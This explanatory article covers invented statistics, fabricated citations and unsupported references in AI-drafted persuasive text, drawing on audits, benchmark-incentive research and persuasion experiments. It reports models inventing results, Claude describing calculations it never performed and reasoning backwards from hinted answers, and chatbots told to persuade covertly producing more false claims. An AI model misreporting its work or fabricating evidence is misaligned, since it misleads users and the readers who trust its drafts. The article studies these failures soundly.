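# Invented Figures and Sources in Persuasive Writing Drafted by AI

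## What an invented figure is and how a language model comes to write one

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to draft funding pitches, opinion pieces, policy briefs and research summaries. Each assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text. The drafts usually read well, but some contain statistics, references, results or quotations that the model made up. Researchers call this hallucination, a broad term that also covers errors such as wrong birthdays and miscounted letters. An invented figure is one kind of hallucination, a number, result or statistic in a draft that comes from no source or data. Invented figures matter most in persuasive writing, where much of the argument depends on numbers and studies and someone puts their name to the text.

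### Five faults in one paragraph

The pitch below is made up. So is the charity, Tollbridge Readers, which supposedly runs evening classes in checking online information.

> In our region, 43% of school leavers shared a false health story online last year. A 2021 trial by Hensley and Okoro, in the *Quarterly of Applied Media Literacy*, found that six evening classes protect a learner for five years. Walters and Wilder have shown that an hour with a librarian halves the number of false references in students' essays. Our own learners were 31% better at spotting an invented source by the end of the spring course. "I check everything now, and so does my mum," says Dana, 17.

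Every sentence has something wrong with it:

- The 43% is an invented figure. Nobody ran a survey and no document contains the number.
- The trial by Hensley and Okoro is a fabricated reference, meaning a citation to a work that does not exist.
- Walters and Wilder are real researchers with a real study, but the study is about something else. As *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes it, they had two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then checked the 636 references by hand. Librarians and students' essays do not come into it. This is an unsupported citation.
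- The 31% is another invented figure, and a worse one for the charity, because it describes the charity's own work. Tollbridge never tested its learners.
- Dana never spoke those words, so the quotation is an invention too.

Ordinary faults can appear in the same places as inventions. If a real survey had found 42.7%, writing 43% would be rounding. If the survey dated from 2014, the figure would be stale. If a real Dana had said "I check everything now, when I remember to" and the draft dropped the last four words, that would be selective quotation. Any of these can mislead as badly as an invention, but an editor can trace each one back to a document and inspect it.

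A human lie is harder to tell apart from a figure invented by a language model, because the printed words may be identical and the difference lies in what the person knew. Tollbridge's director could type 31% knowing that nobody had tested the learners. Someone who signs an AI draft may sincerely believe the number, assuming the assistant took it from a source.

An invented figure can also turn out to be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but mentions that they are also commonly defined as output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The second definition suits a pitch better because even if 43% happened to be right, Tollbridge would have no survey to show a funder who asked for it.

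### From the next word to the missing statistic

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until it predicts real text well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language.

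In a funding appeal, a sentence that begins "Our own learners were" usually goes on to give a result, and a percentage is a good prediction for that result. The model makes this prediction without checking Tollbridge's records. If the earlier text contains no test result, the model can still produce a number of about the right size and style.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models invent facts because of limits on what anyone could learn from the data. They don't think autocomplete is to blame, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. OpenAI illustrates the argument with pet photographs. Given millions of labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to read a pet's birthday off its photograph, because birthdays follow no pattern. Most one-off facts also lack the kind of pattern that makes spelling learnable.

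The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Take any language model and use it as a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the yes-or-no test − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

δ measures how far the model's probabilities, at that cutoff, depart from the frequencies in the text it learned from. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The middle term is also small for a birthday, because there are 364 wrong dates for the one right date. If the training text never gave the date, the model has no way to tell the right date from the wrong ones in the yes-or-no test, so its writing must contain errors. For facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly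 once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These results hold even when the training text contains no mistakes.

A regional statistic in a pitch is close to the worst case. Even if someone had counted the school leavers in Tollbridge's region, the count might appear in only one council report.

The argument from rare facts does not easily explain invented references. Authors publicise their papers, so a title appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, and a model should be fairly reliable at reproducing it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this difficulty in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper in *Nature*, and suggest that the errors arise because a neural network stores publication titles less reliably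 than a database would.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 records by hand. The model's recall depended heavily on how often a paper had been cited. It began to grow more reliable at around 90 citations and was nearly word-perfect from about 1,250. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts. Co-authors and journal names needed roughly 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citations, and Niimi suggests that the model supplies a year typical of the topic.

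A language model can invent a reference by combining parts of real ones. When asked for papers on a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 article by "Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B." and others. Some of the surnames belonged to real authors, the opening of the title came from a real paper, and the journal was genuine. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that Walters and Wilder found a similar pattern in older models, which attached real authors' names to fictitious titles. A real author's surname is therefore weak evidence that the cited article exists.

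Niimi studied one model and one research field, so the thresholds of 90 and 1,250 should not be generalized far. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank when unsure, but 17 of the 100 records still matched no known paper, and that problem probably does extend to other models and research fields.

### Why exact digits mislead

The citation for the fictitious marketing article included a volume, an issue and page numbers (12(1), 1–10). GPT-4.1 was least accurate at recalling details of this kind, which also make a reference look as though someone had consulted the journal.

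The 43% in the pitch works in the same way. It implies that somebody defined a false health story, asked a known number of school leavers and counted the answers, while "many" implies none of that. A funder cannot see the survey and takes the exact figure as evidence that one was done. This is reasonable as long as people write the figures, because a person who types 43% has either looked something up or knowingly made it up, and most people would rather not make it up. A language model can write "43%" as easily as "many", so the exact figure is no longer a sign that anyone counted. How far an exact figure sways a particular reader is an empirical question. This argument assumes only that readers take precision as a sign of measurement.

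Kalai and colleagues observe that people bluffing on exams tend to invent a specific answer, such as "September 30", rather than a vague one, such as "Sometime in autumn". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different dates, all wrong.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers put the model through post-training, which shapes how it answers. One aim is to make it decline when it lacks the information, and this works to a degree. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to follow the computations inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found that a circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" was on by default, and that a well-known name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's,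 switched it off. Asked about a "Michael Batkin", the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same misfire happens without any tampering when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. The method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and the examples are brief questions. But a pitch about literacy or malaria contains many familiar names, so the misfire probably happens there too.

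Anthropic also found that the model reported work it had not done. Asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes gave an answer and described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When the prompt hinted at an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it. Tollbridge's 31% is similar. A request for a pitch supplies the conclusion (the classes work) but not the evidence, which is one reason to suspect that asking a model to persuade makes invention worse.

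Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training does not remove the habit of guessing because of how tests are scored. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead lost L points, a guess with probability p of being right would have an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L, while "I don't know" would still score 0.

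| Chance that the guess is right | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

When errors cost nothing, even the hopeless guess beats silence. To make guessing pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t), which for 75% gives 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at this point and the 2026 version has 3. That is a slip, with the correct formula in plain view, and a fair example of a wrong number that nobody invented.)

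OpenAI reports an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

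Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit. For the 2026 version, they ran an experiment on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When scoring included a one-point penalty for errors, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who cares about accuracy scores therefore has a reason to leave the safeguard out. The experiment doesn't show whether any developer did so for that reason, and the link between benchmark scores and the habits of a released model remains an inference, though it seems a reasonable one.

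The same experiment also suggests that a warning may not be enough to fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues wrote the scoring rule into the question, and the models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the double-answer safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

These are trivia questions with one right answer, and nobody writes "I don't know" in a funding pitch. The honest equivalent in a pitch is a sentence without a number, or a bracketed blank for the charity to fill in. A model that has learned to guess on tests will probably make up a number for the pitch too, though this extrapolates from quizzes to prose.

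Researchers disagree to some extent about whether hallucination can be eliminated, though their positions look compatible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer such claims with a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, so they would presumably count a refusal as a failure too. Someone commissioning a pitch, however, often wants the model to refuse when it doesn't know.

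### What search and documents change

Many assistants can now search the web or read files that the user supplies. A draft's factual claims can therefore be restricted to retrieved or supplied sources, which is called grounding. The model no longer has to reconstruct a rare fact from training, because the page that contains it is part of the text the model is continuing. Grounding helps only if the assistant searches or reads the files. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for. None searched the web, either because it had no access or didn't use it, and all three confidently gave wrong expansions.

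If Tollbridge's assistant does search, the fabricated trial by Hensley and Okoro is the fault most likely to disappear, since a real paper on media literacy is easy to find. It may not disappear entirely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses that assistants cite are fabricated.

The claim about Walters and Wilder is much harder to catch. A search brings up their paper, the link works, and the right names are at the top. An editor would have to read the paper to find out that it has nothing to do with librarians. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* therefore separates the question of whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. Search mostly helps with the first. It may even replace some fabricated references with real sources that don't support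 the claim, and these errors take longer to catch.

A search can replace the 43% with a real figure only if somebody has published a count. Otherwise, it returns national figures, figures for adults, or figures about something slightly different, and the sentence still has a gap where the number should go. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that some questions can't be answered however good the search is, so scoring that rewards guessing still does so when a model can search.

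The 31% and Dana's words would have to come from inside the charity, so no web page can supply them. If Tollbridge shared its files, the assistant could quote from any interview notes in them. But if the course folder holds only an attendance list with 31 names, the assistant could still turn 31 learners into a 31% improvement, and the number would then appear to have a source.

A deep research agent, an AI system that searches and reads over many steps before writing a report, may pass notes from one model to another, and citations can be lost along the way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checks each sentence in such a chain against the material it was based on. Some sentences are not fully supported. Others are supported but have lost their citation, or have citations that cover only part of the claim. In one of the three systems it examined, unsupported sentences were the main problem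 at every stage, while in the other two, citation errors became the main problem at later stages. An editor reading the final report cannot easily tell these problems apart, because a true figure that lost its citation three steps earlier looks the same as one that never had a source.

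## How often AI assistants invent references and figures

The strongest assistants of late 2026 rarely invent a reference. Older and free ones do it more often. The number of invented references in published research was rising fast when researchers last counted. Nobody appears to have measured how often assistants make up a figure like Tollbridge's 31%, which has no citation to look up.

### Tests of the assistants

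In an often-quoted finding from 2023, Walters and Wilder reported that 55% of the references in GPT-3.5's literature reviews were fake, compared with 18% in GPT-4's, as summarized by IntuitionLabs (2026). For *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) gave three assistants the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews (surveys of all the studies on a medical question) and asked for the matching studies. They counted a reference as hallucinated if two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that definition, 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references were hallucinated, 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91.4% of Google Bard's. GPT-3.5's rate was about three times GPT-4's in the first study but only about 1.4 times in the second. These rates depend on the model, the task and the definition used, so it's a mistake to apply any one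 of them to AI in general.

These models are also obsolete. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the set-ups of 50 widely cited findings about language models, including the 55% figure, on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by model release date. They call a finding expired if its trend line had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026. They found that 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

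The 55% is among the expired findings. Given the 2023 prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a reference, though some other models still did. A finding can count as "expired" even if models still fabricate a noticeable share of references. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so if Queen and Zou measured the effect as the plain share of fake references, a fitted rate of 10% would also have qualified, and individual models can be well above the fitted rate. The results for the newest models are better evidence than the label. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets them as showing that current frontier models fabricate references at a rate at or near zero, and remarks that anything above 0.00% is still too high.

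Two related findings still hold, though less strongly than before: models hallucinate about niche subjects, and they invent names of software packages for programmers to install. Hallucination about niche subjects matters more for a pitch like Tollbridge's, whose subject is very niche.

In legal drafting, progress seems to have stalled, at least among free models. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free models and checked more than 8,000 citations against two case-law databases. The early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5. With GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, the rate rose again to 6.57%, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which made their drafts harder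 to check.

The gap between 6.57% and almost nothing is hard to explain. GPT-5.1 is older than the models Queen and Zou singled out, the version tested was free, and the task was law. Any of these differences could account for the gap, but the two studies can't show which. Someone using a free assistant in a specialised field should probably expect a rate closer to 6.57%.

Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from search tools built for academic literature, a category that includes Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. Tay concludes that these tools almost never produce a false reference, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation, whereas a chatbot leaves verification to the model. The sample is small, and even finding no false references in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about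 3%, but the way the tools work makes the result believable.

The rates published in journals are mostly for models that have since been replaced. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, dated the newest model in each of 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and November 2026. The median age of those models at publication was 474 days. At that age, the newest model in a typical study published in December 2026 would date from about August 2025. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor was released.

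Slow publication is only part of the reason that journal articles study older models. Of the articles that came out after a newer model, 80.6% reached the journal when that model already existed. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, studied models that were about 109 days newer at posting than the models in journal manuscripts were at submission. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) lists two examples from December 2025: a preprint on finance exams whose newest model was about 21 days old, and a journal article on tutoring software that ran on a version about 519 days old.

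Only 11 of Queen and Zou's 50 findings had persisted or grown, so a rate from a 2024 model is a poor guide to what a current one will do. An old result may still hold, though, and Gabashvili measured the age of the models but did not check whether the findings had failed.

### Counting fakes in published papers

Tests of models don't account for what happens after an assistant invents a reference. The writer may notice and delete it, or an editor may catch it if the writer doesn't. Audits of published papers count the fake references that both missed.

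Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dating from January 2020 onwards. The papers came from three preprint servers, arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities), and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

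The team looked for references whose titles don't exist. A program extracted each title and searched for exact or close matches in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then set aside unmatched items that weren't academic works, such as news articles, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting garbled titles a second time reduced it to 1.54%. The team searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found a clear record or signs that several papers had cited the same title.

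A reference with a misspelled word in its title usually matches, because the process allows for such errors, and a wrong page number or year makes no difference. Some genuine references still fail to match because they are badly formatted or no catalogue lists them. To account for these, Zhao and colleagues looked at how the share of unmatched references changed over time. It was roughly flat before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they took that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated, without labelling any individual reference a fake.

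By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have taken in 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Most of the papers behind the increase look normal and have a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which half or more failed rose by only 0.1 points.

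Language models are probably the main cause. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same is true of individual papers. The correlation is moderate and leaves room for other causes, but the models very likely contributed.

Joe Shockman of the company Grounded AI, quoted in *Nature*, calls references stitched together from real ones "Frankenstein" citations. Zhao and colleagues' title check misses these fakes when they combine a real paper's full title with another author's name and journal. The researchers regard their estimate as a lower bound, partly because their method is lenient.

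The other large audit is *Fabricated citations*, a letter that a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers 2,471,758 open-access papers from PubMed Central. The team found that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz told the journalist Lin (林, 2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the number of fabricated references rose from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers. The 2026 figures imply one or two in a typical affected paper, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that fabricated references are thinly spread.

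Topaz's team labeled references individually. Topaz explained that older errors were mostly careless ones, such as a wrong page number or a misreported finding, and the cited paper existed. The new fakes cite papers that don't exist, but they are correctly formatted, name real specialists, fit the topic and have plausible dates. The hard part was distinguishing these fakes from honest mistakes and from harmless habits such as shortened titles. The team screened the references in several layers, one of which used a language model, and independent human reviewers checked the results.

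Lin gives the number of references to be verified as more than 97 million, so even one false alarm per thousand would produce more than 97,000 false alarms. Topaz puts the final accuracy at 91%. That presumably describes the references the system flagged, since 91% accuracy across all the references would mean millions of mistakes.

Over the whole period, review articles had 16.7 fakes per 10,000, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, and Topaz adds that researchers most often turn to AI for help when summarising a large amount of literature. When the team did its count, 98.4% of the affected papers had no correction or retraction.

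The two audits point in the same direction but report very different rates. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have 51 references on average, so a rate of 0.27% comes to about 14 invented references per hundred papers. That is more than twenty times Topaz's rate for early 2026 in the same archive, which comes to about 0.6 per hundred papers.

Part of the gap must come from the methods. Topaz's team needed good evidence before they called a reference fabricated, so they missed some fakes. Zhao and colleagues counted all unmatched references above the old baseline. Their count includes fakes that nobody could prove individually, but also anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as citations to very recent work that the catalogues had not yet listed. Their sensitivity tests gave consistent results, but the true level could still plausibly lie anywhere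 between the two estimates. Anyone who quotes either estimate should also give its method.

### From a rate to a document

These percentages look small because they are rates per reference, while an editor signs off a whole document. If each reference has a probability r of being invented, and a text has n of them, the chance of at least one fake is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 2% of references are invented, the chance that all 12 references in a text are real is 0.98^12, or 78.5%. The chance of at least one fake is therefore 21.5%, or about one text in five.

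A rate of 2% is realistic. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.91% for SSRN, whose working papers on social science and law are more like policy briefs than anything else in either audit.

| Where the rate comes from | Rate per reference | At least one fake in 12 references | At least one fake in 40 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central articles, August 2025 | 0.27% | 3% | 10% |
| arXiv preprints, August 2025 | 0.39% | 5% | 14% |
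| SSRN working papers, August 2025 | 1.91% | 21% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 (free tier), legal drafts | 6.57% | 56% | 93% |

The first three rows cover finished papers, in which people chose many of the references themselves and could check the rest. The last row covers raw output, so it is the better guide to an unchecked draft.

The calculation assumes that each reference is independently real or fake, but fakes cluster because some writers paste in a whole list from an assistant while others look up every entry. On SSRN, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by two percentage points, which suggests a lot of clustering. With clustering, fewer texts contain any fakes, but the affected texts contain more of them. The average is still 0.24 fakes per text if each has 12 references and 2% of references are fake.

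### Why published fakes rose while the models improved

The dates explain much of the puzzle. Zhao and colleagues' data stop in August 2025 and Topaz's in early 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in which Queen and Zou found almost no fabrication, came out later, so neither audit covers papers written with them. The number of published fakes may have started to fall since then, but nobody has counted yet.

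But models were already improving between 2023 and 2025, and the fakes multiplied anyway. It helps to split the number of invented references in print into four factors:

references written × share that an assistant supplied × share of those it invented × share that nobody caught

Better models reduce only the third factor. If the invention rate halves while assistants supply three times as many references, the number of fakes still rises by half. The second factor doesn't have to be large. At an invention rate of 2%, if nobody caught any fakes, assistants would have had to supply only about a fifth of arXiv's references to produce the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated.

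Growing use is therefore the most likely main cause, and the timing supports this. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, although many researchers were using language models to polish their prose by early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise may have steepened with the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which supply references as well as sentences, but they did not test this explanation.

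Topaz attributes the same turning point to publication delay. A biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so text written with the first popular chatbots reached the archive some months later. Delay can't fully explain the turning point, because preprint servers, where papers don't wait for peer review, show their steepest growth from the same time, and 200 days is less than seven months. Delay matters more for recent papers. A paper published in January 2026 was probably submitted in the summer or autumn of 2025, and gives no evidence about the models of late 2026.

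Older and free models probably contributed too, though the evidence is indirect. The legal test shows that free models can stop improving, or get worse, while the best ones get better. The people whose papers contain invented references are also the most likely to be short of money and experience. Zhao and colleagues compared them with authors who published in the same field at the same time. The last author on an affected paper had 62% fewer earlier publications on arXiv and 73% fewer on SSRN, and single authors and small teams had higher rates of invented references than large teams. Relative to the comparison group, the affected authors' output had roughly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN by 2025, so the writers most prone to the problem now account for more of what gets written. The audit can't show which assistant they used or whether they paid for it.

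The role of search is the least clear of these. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 without search invented references far more often than the search tools Tay tested. No audit records whether writers had search on. If most had left it off, that would explain many of the fake references. But Zhao and colleagues link the surge to the arrival of search, and fakes kept rising as search spread. Both could be true if search led people to trust assistants with their reference lists before it made those lists reliable.

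Most invented references in the preprints studied by Zhao and colleagues survived moderation or peer review. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had about 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got past moderation. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review. Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told Lin in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (2026) that existing tools cannot reliably spot the most realistic fakes.

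Some of the rise may not involve a language model. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that correspond to no real publication. A careful author, or a new assistant with search switched on, can find one of these entries and mistakenly cite it as real. The audit then undercounts fabricated references, because it accepts titles that several papers have cited. Paper mills, which are businesses that produce papers for sale, are another source. Topaz stresses that the *Lancet* audit established how common fabricated references are but not what caused them.

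### Unsupported citations and bare numbers

Fabricated references are the easiest fault to count, because a title either exists or doesn't. Unsupported citations, where a real paper is cited for a claim it doesn't support, are harder to count, and Zhao and colleagues describe them as the more common problem. They haven't declined in the way fabricated references have. Tay names them as the main remaining fault in the academic search tools. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that even the most advanced models frequently cite the wrong medical papers.

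Any rate for unsupported citations also depends on how strictly the checker reads. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether a trial of adults supports a sentence about school leavers. Liu and colleagues distinguish between kinds of citation error in legal writing. A citation can point to the right case but the wrong page, the quoted words can differ from the judge's, or a correctly cited case can fail to establish the legal point. These errors need different checks, all of which require the text of the judgment, whereas a database lookup is enough to expose a case that doesn't exist.

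There is much less evidence about numbers given without a citation. No study seems to have counted invented figures in AI-drafted pitches or advertising copy, and there is no general rate for research summaries either. The closest evidence is a small experiment in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026), in which four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, wrote 36 academic-style documents under looser and stricter instructions about citations. Stricter instructions were associated with more invalid references. When citations weren't required, the systems more often made unsupported claims instead. People usually request pitches without requiring citations, so a low rate of fake references may be little help to an editor checking one. But the experiment looked at conceptual claims in academic prose, and it included only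 nine documents per system.

Some individual cases are well documented. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. The summary credited the paper with proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%, and it also got the year wrong. The paper was a qualitative study that never looked at memory and contained no such number. Illingworth would not have caught the invented result without having co-written the paper. The case shows that a leading assistant could still invent a result in 2026 when summarising a real paper, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

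A bare number is hard to check because there is no source to look up. An editor can show that Hensley and Okoro's trial is fake by searching for its title and not finding it, but showing that "43% of school leavers" is fake would mean ruling out every survey that might contain it, including unpublished ones. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about policy memos, which have no equivalent of a citation index. They expect invention to be more common and harder to detect in such documents than in science, which is a sensible guess.

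A controlled test would avoid this problem. A researcher could give an assistant a fact sheet about a fictional charity, ask for a funding pitch, and count every number in the pitch that is neither on the sheet nor calculable from it. Because the charity doesn't exist, no survey could later confirm a figure about its results. The test would cost very little, yet surprisingly nobody seems to have published one. Until someone does, an editor who wants to know how often their assistant invents results will learn more from running the test on it than from any of the percentages above.

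## What happens to accuracy when an assistant is told to persuade

In most of the tests described so far, researchers asked an assistant for a reading list, a literature review or a short answer. A pitch is different because the client has already chosen the conclusion and wants readers to accept it. Some of the best evidence on how this affects accuracy comes from politics, where researchers have had chatbots argue with tens of thousands of people and then checked the chatbots' claims. When the chatbots were told to fill their arguments with facts, they became more persuasive and a larger share of their claims were wrong.

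### How the experiments worked

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, describe three experiments that ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The journal *Science* published the paper in December 2025. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and several universities, and 42,357 adults in the UK took part. (The paper's total of 76,977 participants counts people again when they joined a second or third experiment.)

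Participants first rated a political statement from 0 to 100. One statement was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then discussed their statement with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns and rated it again. The model had instructions to win support for the statement without revealing this aim. A control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or iPhones. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings. The experiments covered 707 statements, on subjects from railways to nuclear weapons, so the results don't depend on the facts of any one dispute.

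Each model also received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, point to what other people thought, or listen before arguing. The information prompt, which matters most here, told the model to persuade with many facts and much evidence. It told the model to lead with data and research findings, cite specific studies and experts, and concentrate on information the user probably didn't have. It did not tell the model to make sure the information was true. People who commission pitches give much the same instruction when they ask for a strong case with plenty of hard evidence.

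GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims that evidence could show to be true or false from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the team counted anything above 50 as accurate. To test the scoring, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages. Their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84, higher than the 0.67 correlation between the two fact-checkers.

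The automatic scores are therefore good enough for comparing prompts. They are less reliable for estimating how many claims were wrong, because a checker that is consistently too strict or too lenient can still produce a high correlation. All 198 messages also came from a single model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was one of the most accurate.

### More facts, and a larger share of them wrong

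By this measure, 81% of all the claims were accurate, even though the models had been told to persuade. But accuracy varied widely between prompts.

The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The runner-up's lead over the basic prompt was a little over half as large, and two of the strategies that psychologists favour, moral reframing and listening first, did worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts to compare, the plausible range runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The evidence is more convincing in a broader analysis of every combination of model, prompt and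 training, where information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among models that developers had already trained.

The same prompt lowered accuracy. These are the results for the four models in the third experiment:

| Model | Claims per conversation, other prompts | Claims per conversation, information prompt | Accurate, other prompts | Accurate, information prompt | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
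|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 90% | 84% | 0.3 → 1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 82% | 72% | 1.5 → 6.2 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | 78% | 62% | 2.0 → 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 73% | 45% | 3.5 → 19.4 |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies the average number of claims by the average share that was inaccurate. It matters most to whoever has to check the text. The number of inaccurate claims rose four- to sixfold for every model, while the share of accurate claims fell by 5 to 28 points. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop in accuracy, from 70% to 56%.

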